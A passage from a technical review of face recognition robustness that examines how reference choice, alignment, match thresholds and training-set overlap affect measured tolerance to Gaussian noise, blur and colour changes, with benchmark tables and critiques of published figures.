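The choice of reference photograph changes how much degradation the system appears to tolerate. Let c be the similarity between the degraded and clean versions of the woman's party photograph. If the degradation pushes the embedding in a direction unrelated to her gallery photograph, her similarity to the gallery photograph falls from 0.62 to about 0.62c. At a match threshold of 0.40, the system rejects her once c drops below about 0.65. If the reference is the clean party photograph, it rejects her only when c drops below 0.40. At c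 = 0.5, she therefore still matches the clean party photograph but no longer matches the gallery photograph, which is the realistic comparison.

Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, tested both kinds of reference with adversarial perturbations, which people add to their photographs to avoid recognition. They used aligned faces of 142 people and averaged the results over four networks. A standard attack made the networks reject 37 percent of the photographs when the reference was the clean original, and 65 percent when the references were other photographs of the same person and a single match was enough for acceptance.

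Part of that difference comes from the match threshold, which has to rise with the number of references because a stranger's best score against several references tends to be higher than their score against a single one. For one network, Parlayıcı and colleagues needed a threshold of 0.228 with one reference and 0.322 with nine to keep false accepts at 1 percent.

### Noise before or after alignment

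Averaging k pixels divides the noise level σ by √k. If the program shrinks the original photograph threefold in each dimension by averaging, a flip threshold of 0.10 on the finished crop corresponds to about 0.30 on the photograph.

That conversion depends on the resizing method. Plain bilinear interpolation computes each new pixel from the four nearest old ones, however large the photograph is. The squared weights add up to 4/9 on average over all positions between those four pixels, so σ falls only to about two thirds of its original value. The flip threshold on the original would then be about 0.15. Both conversions assume that clipping is negligible and that the noise is independent from pixel to pixel. Shrinking the image reduces blotchy noise much less if the blotches extend over many pixels.

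Adversarial perturbations respond differently. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) tested seven face detectors and four interpolation methods on 3,000 photographs of 300 people. The interpolation method made little difference, but changing the detector lowered the attacks' success by up to 78 percent. They used the detectors' crops and did no alignment of their own, so differences between the detectors' boxes changed the network's input. Aligning faces to five landmarks seems to remove most of this effect. With this alignment, Parlayıcı and colleagues found that a standard attack succeeded on 24.4 percent of photographs with one detector and 25.2 percent with another.

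In Parlayıcı and colleagues' tests, perturbations also moved the detected landmarks by 2.56 pixels in 256-pixel photographs, and the resulting misalignment increased rejections by 2 to 4 percentage points. A test that perturbs faces after they have been aligned and cropped misses flips caused this way.

### Keeping or changing the match threshold

Liu, Yu and colleagues observe in *OneFace* that benchmarks usually set a separate match threshold for each dataset, while deployed systems use a single fixed one. A phone, for example, keeps the same threshold when its owner walks into a dark room. Kang and colleagues' benchmark, by contrast, uses the optimal threshold for each dataset when it scores commercial services.

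The ten same-person pairs from the earlier example show how a new threshold can hide flips. At a threshold of 0.40, the system rejects two of them and accepts one different-person pair, which scores 0.43. Suppose blur multiplies every same-person similarity by 0.7 and leaves the different-person pairs unchanged. At 0.40, the system now rejects four same-person pairs, so two decisions have flipped. If the tester picks a threshold that minimises errors on the blurred images, such as 0.26, the system rejects only one same-person pair, fewer than the two it rejected on the clean images at 0.40.

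Real blur has a broadly similar effect. In *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023), blurring the probes lowered same-person similarities but had no large effect on the different-person distribution. If different-person scores hardly move, the threshold that keeps the same false match rate hardly moves either. However, choosing a new threshold for the best accuracy can reduce rejections by accepting more false matches.

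*A Deployment Study of Identity-Gated Drone Gesture Control* (2026) gives a small example from a drone that accepts commands only from its enrolled operator. At a fixed threshold of 0.18, the false rejection rate rose from 0.32 percent on selected still photographs to 7.3 percent on the drone's own video. At 0.55, the stricter threshold the drone used in practice, the rate reached 35.1 percent. Separate thresholds for granting and withdrawing access reduced this to 19.3 percent on the same frames. The increase from 0.32 percent is a rough figure, because there were 76 still photographs of the operator and a single rejection among them would be 1.3 percent.

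### Faces the detector misses

Flip rates depend on whether faces the detector misses count as flips. If the detector misses 4 percent of faces and the network flips 1 percent of the rest, the flip rate is about 5 percent when missed faces count and 1 percent when they are dropped. Dropping them therefore makes the 5 percent flip threshold appear at a higher σ. It also changes the sample as the noise increases. If the detector loses the hardest photographs first, the flip rate among the remaining ones may even fall.

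Parlayıcı and colleagues count a missed face as a successful evasion, because a system that finds no face can't match it. That suits a person trying to avoid recognition, but a study of embeddings needs separate curves for missed faces and failed matches. Combining them can change the results substantially, since the commercial services in Kang and colleagues' benchmark refused between 49 and 90 percent of images with Gaussian noise.

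### An audit of the wrong input and the wrong threshold

Parlayıcı and colleagues found most of these problems together when they examined 13 methods for protecting photographs from face recognition, published between 2021 and 2026. They read the evaluation code where it was available. Among the methods whose procedure they could establish, only TIP-IM, from 2021, aligned the faces during evaluation. One other used a dataset of already aligned pictures, and the rest shrank the whole photograph or cropped a box around the face. Ten methods used the same four match thresholds, and none of the papers explains where they came from.

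To measure the effect of the input, they passed the same protected files through two procedures. One shrank the whole photograph to the network's input size, and the other detected, aligned and cropped the face as deployed systems do. They used 500 clean photographs to set a separate match threshold for each procedure at a false accept rate of 1 percent. On 1,000 other photographs, the standard attack's success rate fell from 54.8 percent on whole images to 24.4 percent on aligned crops, and their own stronger attack's fell from 92.9 to 86.0 percent. In a smaller test, the success rate of TIP-IM, which its developers had designed for aligned faces, rose from 17.8 to 42.9 percent, so using the wrong input can change which method looks best.

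The inherited match thresholds fit aligned crops fairly well but were too low for whole images:

| Network | Inherited threshold | Threshold needed for 1% on whole images | False accepts with inherited threshold, whole images | False accepts with inherited threshold, aligned crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 0.167 | 0.202 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| IRSE50 | 0.241 | 0.311 | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| FaceNet | 0.409 | 0.483 | 2.4% | 2.0% |
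| MobileFace | 0.302 | 0.402 | 5.4% | 0.8% |

Whole photographs of different people resemble each other more than aligned faces do, because they share backgrounds and framing. The photographs in this test had no identity labels, so a few of the pairs treated as different people could have shown the same person. Parlayıcı and colleagues repeated the test with labelled people and got 1.5 to 8.9 percent on whole images, compared with 0.5 to 2.0 percent on aligned crops.

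They also showed that a difference in success rates is a poor measure of how much the input matters. They ran the standard attack at six strengths, and its success on whole images rose from 3.2 to 96.3 percent. The gap between whole images and aligned crops was 2.7 percentage points at the weakest strength, 22.2 at an intermediate strength and 5.2 at the strongest. This 8.2-fold variation arose mostly because a rate near 0 or 100 percent has little room to change. The average difference in cosine similarity between the two procedures, which doesn't depend on a match threshold, varied only 1.34-fold.

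Although the audit studied adversarial perturbations, its result on match thresholds applies equally to random noise, because it comes from clean photographs. If the match threshold is too low, the system accepts more noisy same-person pairs, and the flip threshold looks too high. The problem with success rates also applies to random noise, because any percentage is bounded by 0 and 100. Two networks that flip 1 and 2 percent of photographs at a low σ may differ greatly at a higher σ. Comparing the σ at which each network reaches the same flip rate, or plotting similarity against σ, shows the difference better.

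The attack's losses on aligned crops do not apply to independent noise. Moving the sampling positions by half a pixel of the resized image lowered the standard attack's success by up to 55.5 percentage points, because the attack had a fine pattern tuned to one pixel grid. Independent noise has no such pattern, and its strength in the crop depends on how many pixels the program averages. In the audit, the whole-image procedure shrank 256 pixels to 112, while the aligned crop shrank about 199 to 112. With full averaging, independent noise would therefore be about 1.28 times stronger in the aligned crop. The face would also be about 1.28 times larger, which should make it easier to recognise, so only a test can show which procedure produces more flips.

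### People the network has already seen

A match threshold can be wrong even with the right input if the test includes people from the network's training data. Dai and colleagues used the MS1MV3 face dataset to test a network trained on WebFace42M, which contains about two million people. They found that 88.6 percent of the people in MS1MV3 also appeared to be in WebFace42M. They then removed these people and any duplicates from the test, without changing the network.

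| False match rate | False non-match rate, everyone | False non-match rate, overlap removed | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.46% | 1.65% | 3.6-fold |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.71% | 4.49% | 6.3-fold |
| 1 in a million | 1.38% | 19.14% | 13.9-fold |

Removing the same number of people at random had no such effect. Part of the increase occurred because same-person pairs were harder to match for people who were not in the training set. The rest came from a higher match threshold. Training pushes the embeddings of different people in the training set apart, so very few pairs of them have high similarity scores, and a low threshold is enough to meet the target false match rate. For a false match rate of 1 in a million, the threshold was 0.339 with everyone included and 0.527 after the removal.

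If the woman's clean similarity is 0.62, the calculation above implies that the system rejects her at the lower threshold once c falls below 0.55, and at the higher one once c falls below 0.85. A tester who uses familiar faces to set the threshold could therefore greatly overstate how much noise it takes to reject her. This is an inference, because Dai and colleagues did not degrade any photographs.

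The error doesn't cancel out when testers compare networks, because each network has its own training data. At a false match rate of 1 in a million, the network trained on WebFace42M had a false non-match rate 3.2 times lower than a public network's before the removal, but only 1.5 times lower afterwards. LFW, which Webster and colleagues used for their curves, has the same weakness. Dai and colleagues cite an earlier count in which 47 percent of the people in LFW also appeared in MS1MV2, a common training set.

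## Experiments with Gaussian noise

Some networks tolerate about twice as much noise as others, even among those that get more than 99 percent of clean pairs right. The most detailed evidence comes from Kang and colleagues, who tested 19 open networks at five noise levels from σ = 0.08 to 0.38. Most networks were still almost as accurate at the lowest level as on clean photographs, but several were little better than guessing at the highest.

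### Nineteen networks at five noise levels

The main test set, LFW, has 6,000 pairs of photographs, half of which show the same person. The network has to decide whether each pair shows one person, so guessing would get 50 percent right. Kang and colleagues added noise to all the aligned photographs, so both photographs in a pair are noisy. They don't give the pixel scale for σ, but *RobustGait* (2025), a benchmark for recognising people by their walk, applies the same five values to pixels scaled from 0 to 1 and clips the result.

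The table shows the percentage of correct decisions for seven of the networks.

| Network | Clean | σ = 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 | Average of the five levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 99.50 | 98.93 | 98.42 | 96.47 | 91.02 | 81.22 | 93.21 |
| AdaFace | 99.83 | 99.70 | 99.57 | 98.02 | 91.68 | 75.65 | 92.92 |
| CosFace-IR | 99.70 | 99.40 | 98.80 | 95.15 | 84.48 | 65.67 | 88.70 |
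| FaceNet | 99.23 | 98.65 | 97.75 | 94.15 | 83.73 | 64.92 | 87.84 |
| TopoFR | 99.78 | 99.37 | 96.72 | 86.52 | 69.85 | 58.47 | 82.18 |
| ShuffleNet | 99.43 | 97.67 | 93.03 | 80.45 | 60.47 | 52.02 | 76.73 |
| SphereFace | 98.20 | 92.65 | 83.20 | 71.30 | 62.37 | 56.12 | 73.13 |

AdaFace (2022) adapts the training margin to the quality of each photograph. TopoFR (2024) is trained to preserve the structure of the image data in the embedding space. ShuffleNet has 1.5 million parameters, compared with 43.8 million for ArcFace.

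Kang and colleagues report an average of 87.68 for AdaFace, but their results at the five noise levels average 92.92. Using the corrected average moves AdaFace from sixth place to second. The reported averages for the other 18 networks match the results at the five levels.

An average over five noise levels also gives little indication of the level at which accuracy starts to fall. Kang and colleagues introduce their benchmark with an example in which "light" noise reduces accuracy to 82.2 percent. That figure matches TopoFR's average over all five levels, including heavy noise at σ = 0.38. At σ = 0.08, TopoFR's accuracy was still 99.37 percent.

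The results at each noise level show more clearly where accuracy starts to fall. The next table counts the networks by the lowest tested σ at which they had lost at least 1 or 5 percentage points of accuracy.

| Noise level σ | First loss of 1 point or more | First loss of 5 points or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 7 networks | 1 network |
| 0.12 | 10 networks | 3 networks |
| 0.18 | 2 networks | 12 networks |
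| 0.26 | none | 3 networks |

Only SphereFace had already lost 5 points of accuracy at σ = 0.08. ArcFace, AdaFace and CosFace-IR did not lose that much until σ = 0.26. If accuracy falls linearly between the tested levels, the loss reaches 5 points at a σ of about 0.11 for ShuffleNet, 0.13 for TopoFR, 0.21 for ArcFace and 0.22 for AdaFace. These values range from 28 to 56 grey levels.

Kang and colleagues repeated the test on CFP-FP, a harder set that pairs frontal photographs with profiles. AdaFace, ArcFace and TopoFR reached the 1-point and 5-point losses at the same tested levels as on LFW. On both sets, AdaFace stayed ahead of ArcFace up to σ = 0.26 but fell behind it at 0.38, so the better choice of the two depends on the expected noise level.

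### From accuracy to flips

A 5-point loss in accuracy means 300 more wrong decisions among the 6,000 pairs. At least 300 decisions have flipped, and probably more, because noise also turns some wrong decisions into right ones. Accuracy doesn't distinguish false rejections from false matches, but if all the additional errors are false rejections, 10 percent of the same-person pairs have flipped from match to non-match.

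The test also differs from a border check, where the passport photo is clean, because it adds noise to both photographs. By the earlier calculation, noise that leaves an embedding with a similarity of 0.8 to its clean version would lower the woman's similarity from 0.62 to about 0.50, or to about 0.40 if her gallery photograph were equally noisy. But noise may push both embeddings in the same direction, which would raise their similarity. The LFW results could therefore overstate or understate the effect of adding noise to only one photograph.

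The match threshold is a larger uncertainty. Kang and colleagues do not say whether they kept each open network's threshold from the clean photographs or chose a new one for the noisy ones. The results don't show which they did, because accuracy approaches 50 percent in heavy noise either way. A system with a fixed threshold would reach the 1-point and 5-point losses at the same noise levels or lower ones, because the best threshold for a set of pairs is at least as accurate as any other.

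*Lightweight Test-time Adaptation for Robust Out-of-distribution Face Recognition in Web Services* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested a 100-layer version of TopoFR on photographs of older Korean celebrities. With Gaussian noise at σ = 0.38, same-person pairs had an average similarity of 0.61 and different-person pairs 0.55. On clean photographs from another of the paper's test sets, different-person pairs averaged about 0.005, so a match threshold of 0.2 would have been reasonable there, well below the 0.55 average under noise.

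Under the heavy noise, a threshold of 0.2 would accept almost every pair, and accuracy would be close to 50 percent, but Seo and colleagues report 60.65 percent. If the similarities follow normal distributions, the best threshold for the noisy pairs is about 0.58, which gives an accuracy of 59 percent. Seo and colleagues must therefore have reset the threshold, as is usual under LFW's protocol, where the tester chooses it on nine tenths of the pairs and applies it to the rest. With a fixed threshold, their system would have failed by accepting pairs of different people as matches, which the reported accuracy does not show.

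### The same network on other photographs

Seo and colleagues also measured how one network's tolerance changes with the test set. They added noise at all five levels, using the same software library as Kang and colleagues.

| Test set | Clean | σ = 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean seniors | 99.18 | 98.23 | 96.77 | 90.70 | 71.95 | 64.70 |
| AgeDB-30 (large age gaps) | 98.12 | 97.10 | 95.48 | 88.98 | 70.65 | 61.35 |
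| CALFW (age differences) | 96.10 | 95.60 | 94.87 | 91.70 | 71.80 | 61.28 |
| CPLFW (pose differences) | 92.93 | 90.92 | 89.23 | 82.12 | 65.77 | 58.67 |
| CFP-FP (frontal and profile) | 98.23 | 96.63 | 94.10 | 88.59 | 73.50 | 64.91 |

At σ = 0.18, the network lost 10.8 points on CPLFW but only 4.4 on CALFW. An early loss on CPLFW would be expected because its faces differ in pose. Age differences explain the results less well, since both CALFW and AgeDB-30 contain them, but the network lost 9.1 points on AgeDB-30. The loss first exceeded 5 points at σ = 0.18 on four of the five sets and at σ = 0.26 on CALFW.

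On LFW, the network's accuracy was 99.15 percent at σ = 0.12, 99.33 percent at 0.18 and 80.45 percent at 0.26. The middle value is probably a mistake, because accuracy fell steadily on every other set. Repeated measurements in the paper also vary. For the same network, the same Korean photographs and σ = 0.38, accuracy is 64.70 percent in one table and 60.65 percent in another, so a difference of a point or two between networks in heavy noise may mean little.

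### Which networks tolerate noise

Kang and colleagues conclude that accuracy on clean photographs does not predict robustness to corruption. TopoFR supports this, since it is third of the 19 on clean photographs and twelfth in noise. As a general statement about Gaussian noise, though, the conclusion is too strong. Across the 19 networks, the correlation between clean accuracy and accuracy in noise is 0.91 at σ = 0.08 and falls to 0.31 at σ = 0.38. (These are calculations from their tables.)

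Networks that were more accurate on clean photographs also lost fewer points at σ = 0.08 (correlation −0.84), so the 0.91 correlation in light noise isn't due only to errors they already made without noise. Without SphereFace, the weakest network, it is still 0.88. Clean accuracy is therefore a useful guide to performance in light noise but a poor one in heavy noise.

Kang and colleagues' comparison of losses casts doubt on their claim that ArcFace came first because of its loss. They compared five networks with the same architecture, IResNet50, each trained with a different loss (the names of these networks end in "-IR"). Averaged over the noise levels, the networks scored 89.23 percent with AM-Softmax, 88.70 with CosFace, 87.05 with ArcFace, 81.77 with ordinary softmax and 80.40 with SphereFace. The ArcFace loss came third, 6 points below the network called ArcFace, which uses the same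 loss with a different architecture.

AM-Softmax and CosFace are essentially the same formula, since both subtract a margin from the cosine, but the two networks responded differently to noise. The CosFace network was 1.2 points better at σ = 0.08 and 6.5 points worse at σ = 0.38. Other details of training, such as the size of the margin, must have caused the difference. With only one network per loss, we can't tell from gaps of this size which loss is best.

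Architecture seems to matter at least as much. Eight of the networks share the CosFace loss, and their averages under noise range from 75.69 percent for MobileNet to 88.70 percent for CosFace-IR. Size doesn't explain the order, since MobileFace, with 1.2 million parameters, scored 84.66 percent, slightly more than a ResNet50 with 40.3 million.

*Beyond aggregate scores* (2026) found even sharper differences between architectures in a different task, which was to tell whether a driver's eyes were open or closed. The score of DeiT-Tiny, a small transformer, fell gradually from 0.969 in mild noise to 0.809 in severe noise (1 is perfect). MobileNetV3-Large and ShuffleNetV2 classified every open eye as closed even in mild noise. Small relatives of these two networks are also among the weakest in Kang and colleagues' test. The advantage of transformers is less evident for faces, where the transformer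 TransFace scored 88.40 and came fifth.

### Other kinds of noise

Kang and colleagues tested four other kinds of noise, also at five levels each. Averaged over the levels, ArcFace scored 93.21 percent with Gaussian noise, 93.02 with shot noise, 94.65 with impulse noise, 95.90 with speckle noise and 88.90 with salt-and-pepper noise. These averages don't show which kind is most harmful, because level 3 of one kind isn't necessarily as strong as level 3 of another.

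Impulse noise allows a fairer comparison with Gaussian noise. It replaces a share p of the pixel values with black or white. Each replacement changes a mid-grey value by 0.5, so the root mean square change is 0.5√p. At the two lowest levels, where p is 3 and 6 percent, this gives 0.087 and 0.122, almost the same as Gaussian noise at 0.08 and 0.12. ArcFace's accuracy was also similar, at 99.05 and 98.35 percent in impulse noise and 98.93 and 98.42 percent in Gaussian noise. This agrees with the straight-line model, in which the effect of many small independent changes depends only on their variance.

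The agreement ends when the noise gets heavy, and accuracy then depends on more than σ. Impulse noise at its highest level, with p at 27 percent, has a root mean square change of 0.26, the same as the fourth level of Gaussian noise, but all 19 networks did worse with the impulse noise. AdaFace, for example, scored 80.80 percent with impulse noise and 91.68 percent with Gaussian noise.

Shot noise imitates the random arrival of light at a camera sensor, and its standard deviation grows with the square root of a pixel's brightness. For a mid-grey pixel, the standard deviation is about 0.09 at the first level and 0.41 at the fifth, a little more than the Gaussian σ at the same levels. This difference may be enough to explain why most networks scored slightly lower with shot noise.

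The published densities for salt-and-pepper noise, which appears to reduce accuracy by far the most, are probably much too low. Kang and colleagues give densities from 0.01 to 0.5 percent of pixels, or roughly 1 to 63 pixels in a 112 by 112 crop. One altered pixel would then have reduced ShuffleNet's accuracy from 99.43 to 83.82 percent, while impulse noise in 3 percent of the values reduced it only to 97.07 percent. The percent signs on the densities are probably an error.

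### Why noise does so much damage

Kang and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that noise disrupts the distribution of the embeddings and so shifts the decision boundary. The second is that the networks rely too much on fine detail, which noise corrupts. Their evidence for the first is a t-SNE plot, a flat map that places similar embeddings close together. It can show that embeddings have moved, but not why, and it distorts the distances between them. Noise in a photograph also moves only the embedding, not the boundary, because the trained network and its threshold stay the same unless the tester resets the threshold.

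Kang and colleagues' pixelation tests bear on the second explanation because they removed fine detail instead of adding noise. The strongest test reduced the photographs to a quarter of their resolution, which would leave a 112-pixel crop with about 28 by 28 distinct blocks. AdaFace still got 99.77 percent of the pairs right, and ShuffleNet 96.93 percent. With Gaussian noise at σ = 0.38, the same networks scored 75.65 and 52.02 percent.

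So these networks don't need fine detail to tell faces apart, but they may still react strongly to false detail. One could test this by adding equally strong noise in coarse and fine patterns and comparing the flip rates. Kang and colleagues did not run this experiment, so their second explanation remains plausible but unproven.

### Attempted remedies

The simplest remedies change the photograph before it enters the network. Kang and colleagues tried three of them on the IResNet50 trained with ordinary softmax, and none improved its average score in Gaussian noise, which was 81.77 percent without them. The score was 81.74 percent with fewer brightness levels, 81.34 percent with random resizing and padding, and 80.61 percent with JPEG compression.

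Adversarial training lowered accuracy in Gaussian noise. The seven networks trained this way scored between 70.63 and 81.08 percent, each below the normally trained IResNet50 with the same type of loss. Much of this drop was already present on clean photographs, where they scored between 84.57 and 94.92 percent instead of more than 99. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite for most image classifiers, possibly because a loss of precision matters more when telling thousands of similar faces apart than when telling cats from lorries.

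Restoring the photograph worked far better. Kang and colleagues used GFPGAN, CodeFormer and DiffBIR, three neural networks that turn a degraded face into a clean-looking one. On images with Gaussian noise, they raised accuracy by an average of 8.9, 8.2 and 4.0 points, respectively.

These gains appear to refer to σ = 0.18 alone. At that level, the 19 networks scored between 71.3 and 98.0 percent before restoration. Adding the gains from GFPGAN puts them all between 95.1 and 98.7 percent, which makes sense if they all received the same restored photographs. Adding the same gains to the five-level averages would put MobileNet ahead of ArcFace, which is hard to believe.

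On this reading, GFPGAN raised SphereFace's accuracy from 71.3 to 95.1 percent and TopoFR's from 86.5 to 98.7. AdaFace was already at 98.0 percent, and GFPGAN lowered it by half a point and DiffBIR by 7 points. A restoration program invents some of the detail it adds, and if a network still recognises the noisy face, that detail can do more harm than the noise. All three programs also lowered average accuracy on photographs with altered brightness or contrast. An operator would therefore want to restore only photographs that are noisy enough, and only for networks that benefit.

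Kang and colleagues also asked general-purpose models that accept images whether two corrupted photographs showed the same person. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, was right 98.98 percent of the time, while two open models answered "no" to nearly everything. The test mixed all 20 kinds of corruption, so there is no separate figure for noise. The test was also probably small, since all four published percentages fit a test of 98 pairs. If so, GPT-4o mini made one mistake, and its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 94 to 99.8 percent.

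Another approach adjusts the network while it is in use. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which subtract an average and divide by a standard deviation, both recorded during training. Noise changes the signals inside the network, so the recorded values no longer fit. Seo and colleagues adapted a method called Tent, which updates these values from the incoming photographs. It also adjusts the scale and shift of each normalisation layer so that the embedding is concentrated in fewer of its entries. The method leaves the rest of the network unchanged and doesn't require identity labels for the photographs.

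On the Korean photographs, one such adjustment per batch of 48 images had these effects:

| Noise level σ | Before | After one adjustment | After three adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 98.05% | 98.00% | 97.12% |
| 0.18 | 88.43% | 92.23% | 90.20% |
| 0.38 | 60.65% | 73.77% | 72.03% |

A single adjustment recovered about a third of the lost accuracy at both σ = 0.18 and σ = 0.38. This suggests that much of the damage is a shift common to all noisy photographs, because applying the same correction to the whole batch could not undo changes that vary randomly between photographs. More adjustments made the results worse, and in light noise adjustment did not improve accuracy.

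The method works better with larger batches. With a 50-layer TopoFR on AgeDB-30 at σ = 0.38, accuracy rose from 60.55 percent to 70.25 percent with batches of 48 and to 72.70 percent with batches of 256. Every photograph in these batches had the same kind and level of corruption. The method would get much less useful data from a phone that processes one face at a time, or from a camera whose pictures are noisy only at night.

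## Experiments with blur, colour changes and combinations

Blur damages face recognition far more than most colour changes. The most direct evidence comes from Nakamura's (2025) MIT thesis, *Transformation Tolerance of Facial Recognition Technology and Informative Evaluation Metrics*, which tested five recent networks on faces with increasing Gaussian blur and with varied colours. Blur had a statistically significant effect on every network, while colour variation had no significant effect on any. However, loss of contrast, which many programs list among the colour changes, did nearly as much damage as defocus blur in the benchmark by Kang and colleagues.

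### Blur crossed with colour

Nakamura modelled each network's performance as an S-shaped curve of blur strength. If guessing gets half of the answers right, the earlier S-shaped formula for flips becomes

A(s) = 0.5 + (A₀ − 0.5) / (1 + (s/s₅₀)^k)

where A₀ is the accuracy on sharp photographs, s₅₀ is the blur width at which half of the advantage over guessing is gone, and k again sets the steepness.

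A colour change can shift the curve without changing A₀. Suppose that A₀ is 99 percent, k is 4, and s₅₀ on a 112-pixel crop is 5 pixels in colour but 4.5 pixels in greyscale (all invented numbers). Accuracy on sharp photographs is then 99 percent in both colour and greyscale, but at a blur width of 4 pixels it is 84.8 percent in colour and 80.2 percent in greyscale. Testing the colour change only on sharp photographs would miss this difference.

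In people, blur and colour do seem to interact. *Transformation Tolerance and Demographic Robustness of Machine-based Face Recognition Systems* (Verma, 2022), an earlier MIT thesis, cites findings that natural colour is important for recognising very blurred faces. Presumably hair and skin colour make up more of the remaining information once blur has hidden the features. Nakamura's result gives no sign that networks rely on colour in this way.

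A real effect can fail to reach significance. With 200 different pairs in each condition, the 4.6-point gap in the invented example would have a standard error of 3.8 points, and fewer than a quarter of such experiments would find it significant. Using the same pairs in both conditions makes the test more sensitive, because differences in difficulty between pairs cancel out.

Verma also tested removing colour separately from changing it, using a ResNet-101 trained on an augmented version of the CASIA-WebFace dataset. Verma made full-colour, greyscale and many hue-shifted versions of the test faces, applied Gaussian blur to each version at several strengths, and compared the results for White, Black and East Asian identities. Greyscale removes colour information, while a hue shift replaces it with false information, so a network that used skin colour to tell people apart should perform better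 on greyscale faces than on green ones.

### People and networks in heavy blur

Nakamura also compared the networks with people in earlier experiments. The best networks did better than people at low blur, but people did better than all five networks at high blur.

The networks' lead on sharp photographs is plausible. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), a study of how well people recognise low-resolution faces, takes its baseline from the Glasgow Face Matching Test, in which 300 untrained people judged 168 pairs of greyscale photographs and averaged 89.9 percent correct. The photographs were sharp, frontal and well lit, and each person's photographs came from a single session. Most networks get more than 99 percent of the pairs in LFW right, but the comparison is rough because the Glasgow test deliberately pairs different people who look alike.

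The survey *Face Recognition in Low Quality Images* (2018) describes people as very poor at recognising blurred and low-resolution faces. This is consistent with Nakamura's result, since people can do badly in heavy blur and still outperform a network whose accuracy is near chance.

Familiarity could also explain part of the gap. In one experiment that the survey describes, changing the distance between camera and subject made unfamiliar faces harder to match, but people matched familiar faces accurately at both distances. Someone who recognises a blurred celebrity has seen that face many times, whereas a face search may have only one gallery photograph of each person.

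Another possible reason is that networks are trained on few blurred faces. *Blur Invariants for Image Recognition* (2023) tested several methods on faces with both blur and white noise. The settings ranged from a blur of 5 by 5 pixels with a signal-to-noise ratio of 50 decibels to a blur of 125 by 125 pixels at 5 decibels. At 5 decibels, the standard deviation of the noise is 56 percent of the image's, so the noise has a σ of about 0.11 for a face whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.2.

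At the heaviest setting with Gaussian blur, a network trained on blurred images identified 99.5 percent of the faces. A method based on blur invariants, which are quantities that a symmetrical blur leaves unchanged, identified 91 percent. However, the test images were degraded copies of the photographs in the database, which are much easier to match than two different photographs. The result shows that a network can learn to identify faces despite heavy blur, but not that it would match people in new photographs.

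### Why removing colour has little effect

Bhatta, Mery and colleagues (2023), in *What's color got to do with it?*, tested the effect of removing colour entirely. They computed the similarity of pairs of photographs from the MORPH mugshot collection in colour and again in greyscale. The correlation between the two scores was about 0.97 for an ArcFace network and 0.96 for a commercial program. Neither version scored consistently higher, whether the people pictured were African-American or Caucasian, men or women.

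Some match decisions can still flip at a correlation of 0.97. If that correlation holds among same-person pairs, and their similarities have a standard deviation of 0.1, removing the colour typically changes a similarity by about 0.025 in either direction. Pairs within that distance of the match threshold may flip. Equal numbers would flip to match and to non-match, so the overall accuracy would hardly change.

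Networks may learn to ignore colour because their training data includes greyscale photographs. In three popular training sets, 6 to 8 percent of the images are effectively greyscale, and 34 to 60 percent of the people have at least one such image. Training aims to give all of a person's photographs similar embeddings, whether or not they are in colour.

To test this, Bhatta and colleagues removed the greyscale images from WebFace4M, a training set of about four million images. They trained some networks on the remaining colour images and others on greyscale copies of them. The 101-layer networks showed no significant difference in accuracy on five standard tests, although most of the test photographs were in colour. The greyscale images in WebFace4M therefore do not explain why networks gain nothing from training on colour.

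Colour probably carries little information about identity. Bhatta and colleagues found that one person's skin colour varies widely between photographs from the web. When they restricted a network's first layer to a single filter, the filter learned to convert the photograph to greyscale, so the rest of the network received only the greyscale image.

Shallow networks do seem to use colour, since an 18-layer network was significantly less accurate when trained on greyscale images. They may also be more sensitive to false colours than deeper ones.

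### Which colour changes and blurs do damage

Kang and colleagues tested their 19 networks on four colour changes and three kinds of blur, again altering both photographs in each LFW pair. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions, averaged over five strengths.

| Change | Least accurate network | Median network | Most accurate network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.20 | 99.50 | 99.83 |
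| Hue shift | 97.11 | 99.45 | 99.81 |
| Brightness | 95.68 | 99.05 | 99.73 |
| Saturation | 96.81 | 98.95 | 99.70 |
| Contrast | 83.81 | 89.24 | 99.10 |
| Zoom blur | 96.62 | 98.95 | 99.58 |
| Motion blur | 87.67 | 93.66 | 96.41 |
| Defocus blur | 79.71 | 87.30 | 94.30 |

Hue shifts had almost no effect, but the test was mild. The first of the five levels is a shift of zero, so the average loss over the other four is a quarter larger than the average in the table. If Kang and colleagues' hue scale of 180 covers the full colour circle, as it does in the OpenCV library, their largest shift of 28 equals 56 degrees, which turns light skin yellowish green.

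SphereFace, which has only 20 layers, lost the most, at 1.09 points. CosFace, which has the same architecture, lost 0.41, while the much deeper CosFace-IR lost 0.08. This fits Bhatta and colleagues' finding that shallow networks use colour, but depth can't be the whole explanation, because FaceNet is also deep and lost 0.42.

All of these operations change brightness as well as colour. For a skin pixel with red, green and blue values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the strongest hue shift increases brightness by about 14 percent, as measured by the standard formula for converting colour to greyscale. The strongest saturation setting removes the blue entirely and makes the pixel about 39 percent darker. The networks evidently tolerate moderate changes in brightness as well as in hue.

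Contrast is the exception. Most networks averaged between 84 and 93 percent, but AdaFace still got 99.10 percent right, so enough of the face must survive. At the strongest level, contrast is 5 percent of the original, and a program could restore it by stretching the pixel values 20-fold. This would also magnify rounding errors from about 0.29 to 5.8 grey levels, which is comparable to noise with σ = 0.023, but most networks lost less than a percentage point even at σ = 0.08. Stretching the contrast before computing the embedding should therefore undo most of the damage, unless compression has already destroyed the faint shading.

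Adversarial training makes networks more sensitive to low contrast. Kang and colleagues' seven adversarially trained networks lost 24 to 33 points to low contrast, compared with 9 to 10 for five normally trained IResNet50 networks. This agrees with the drop that Ford and colleagues found for small pictures of objects.

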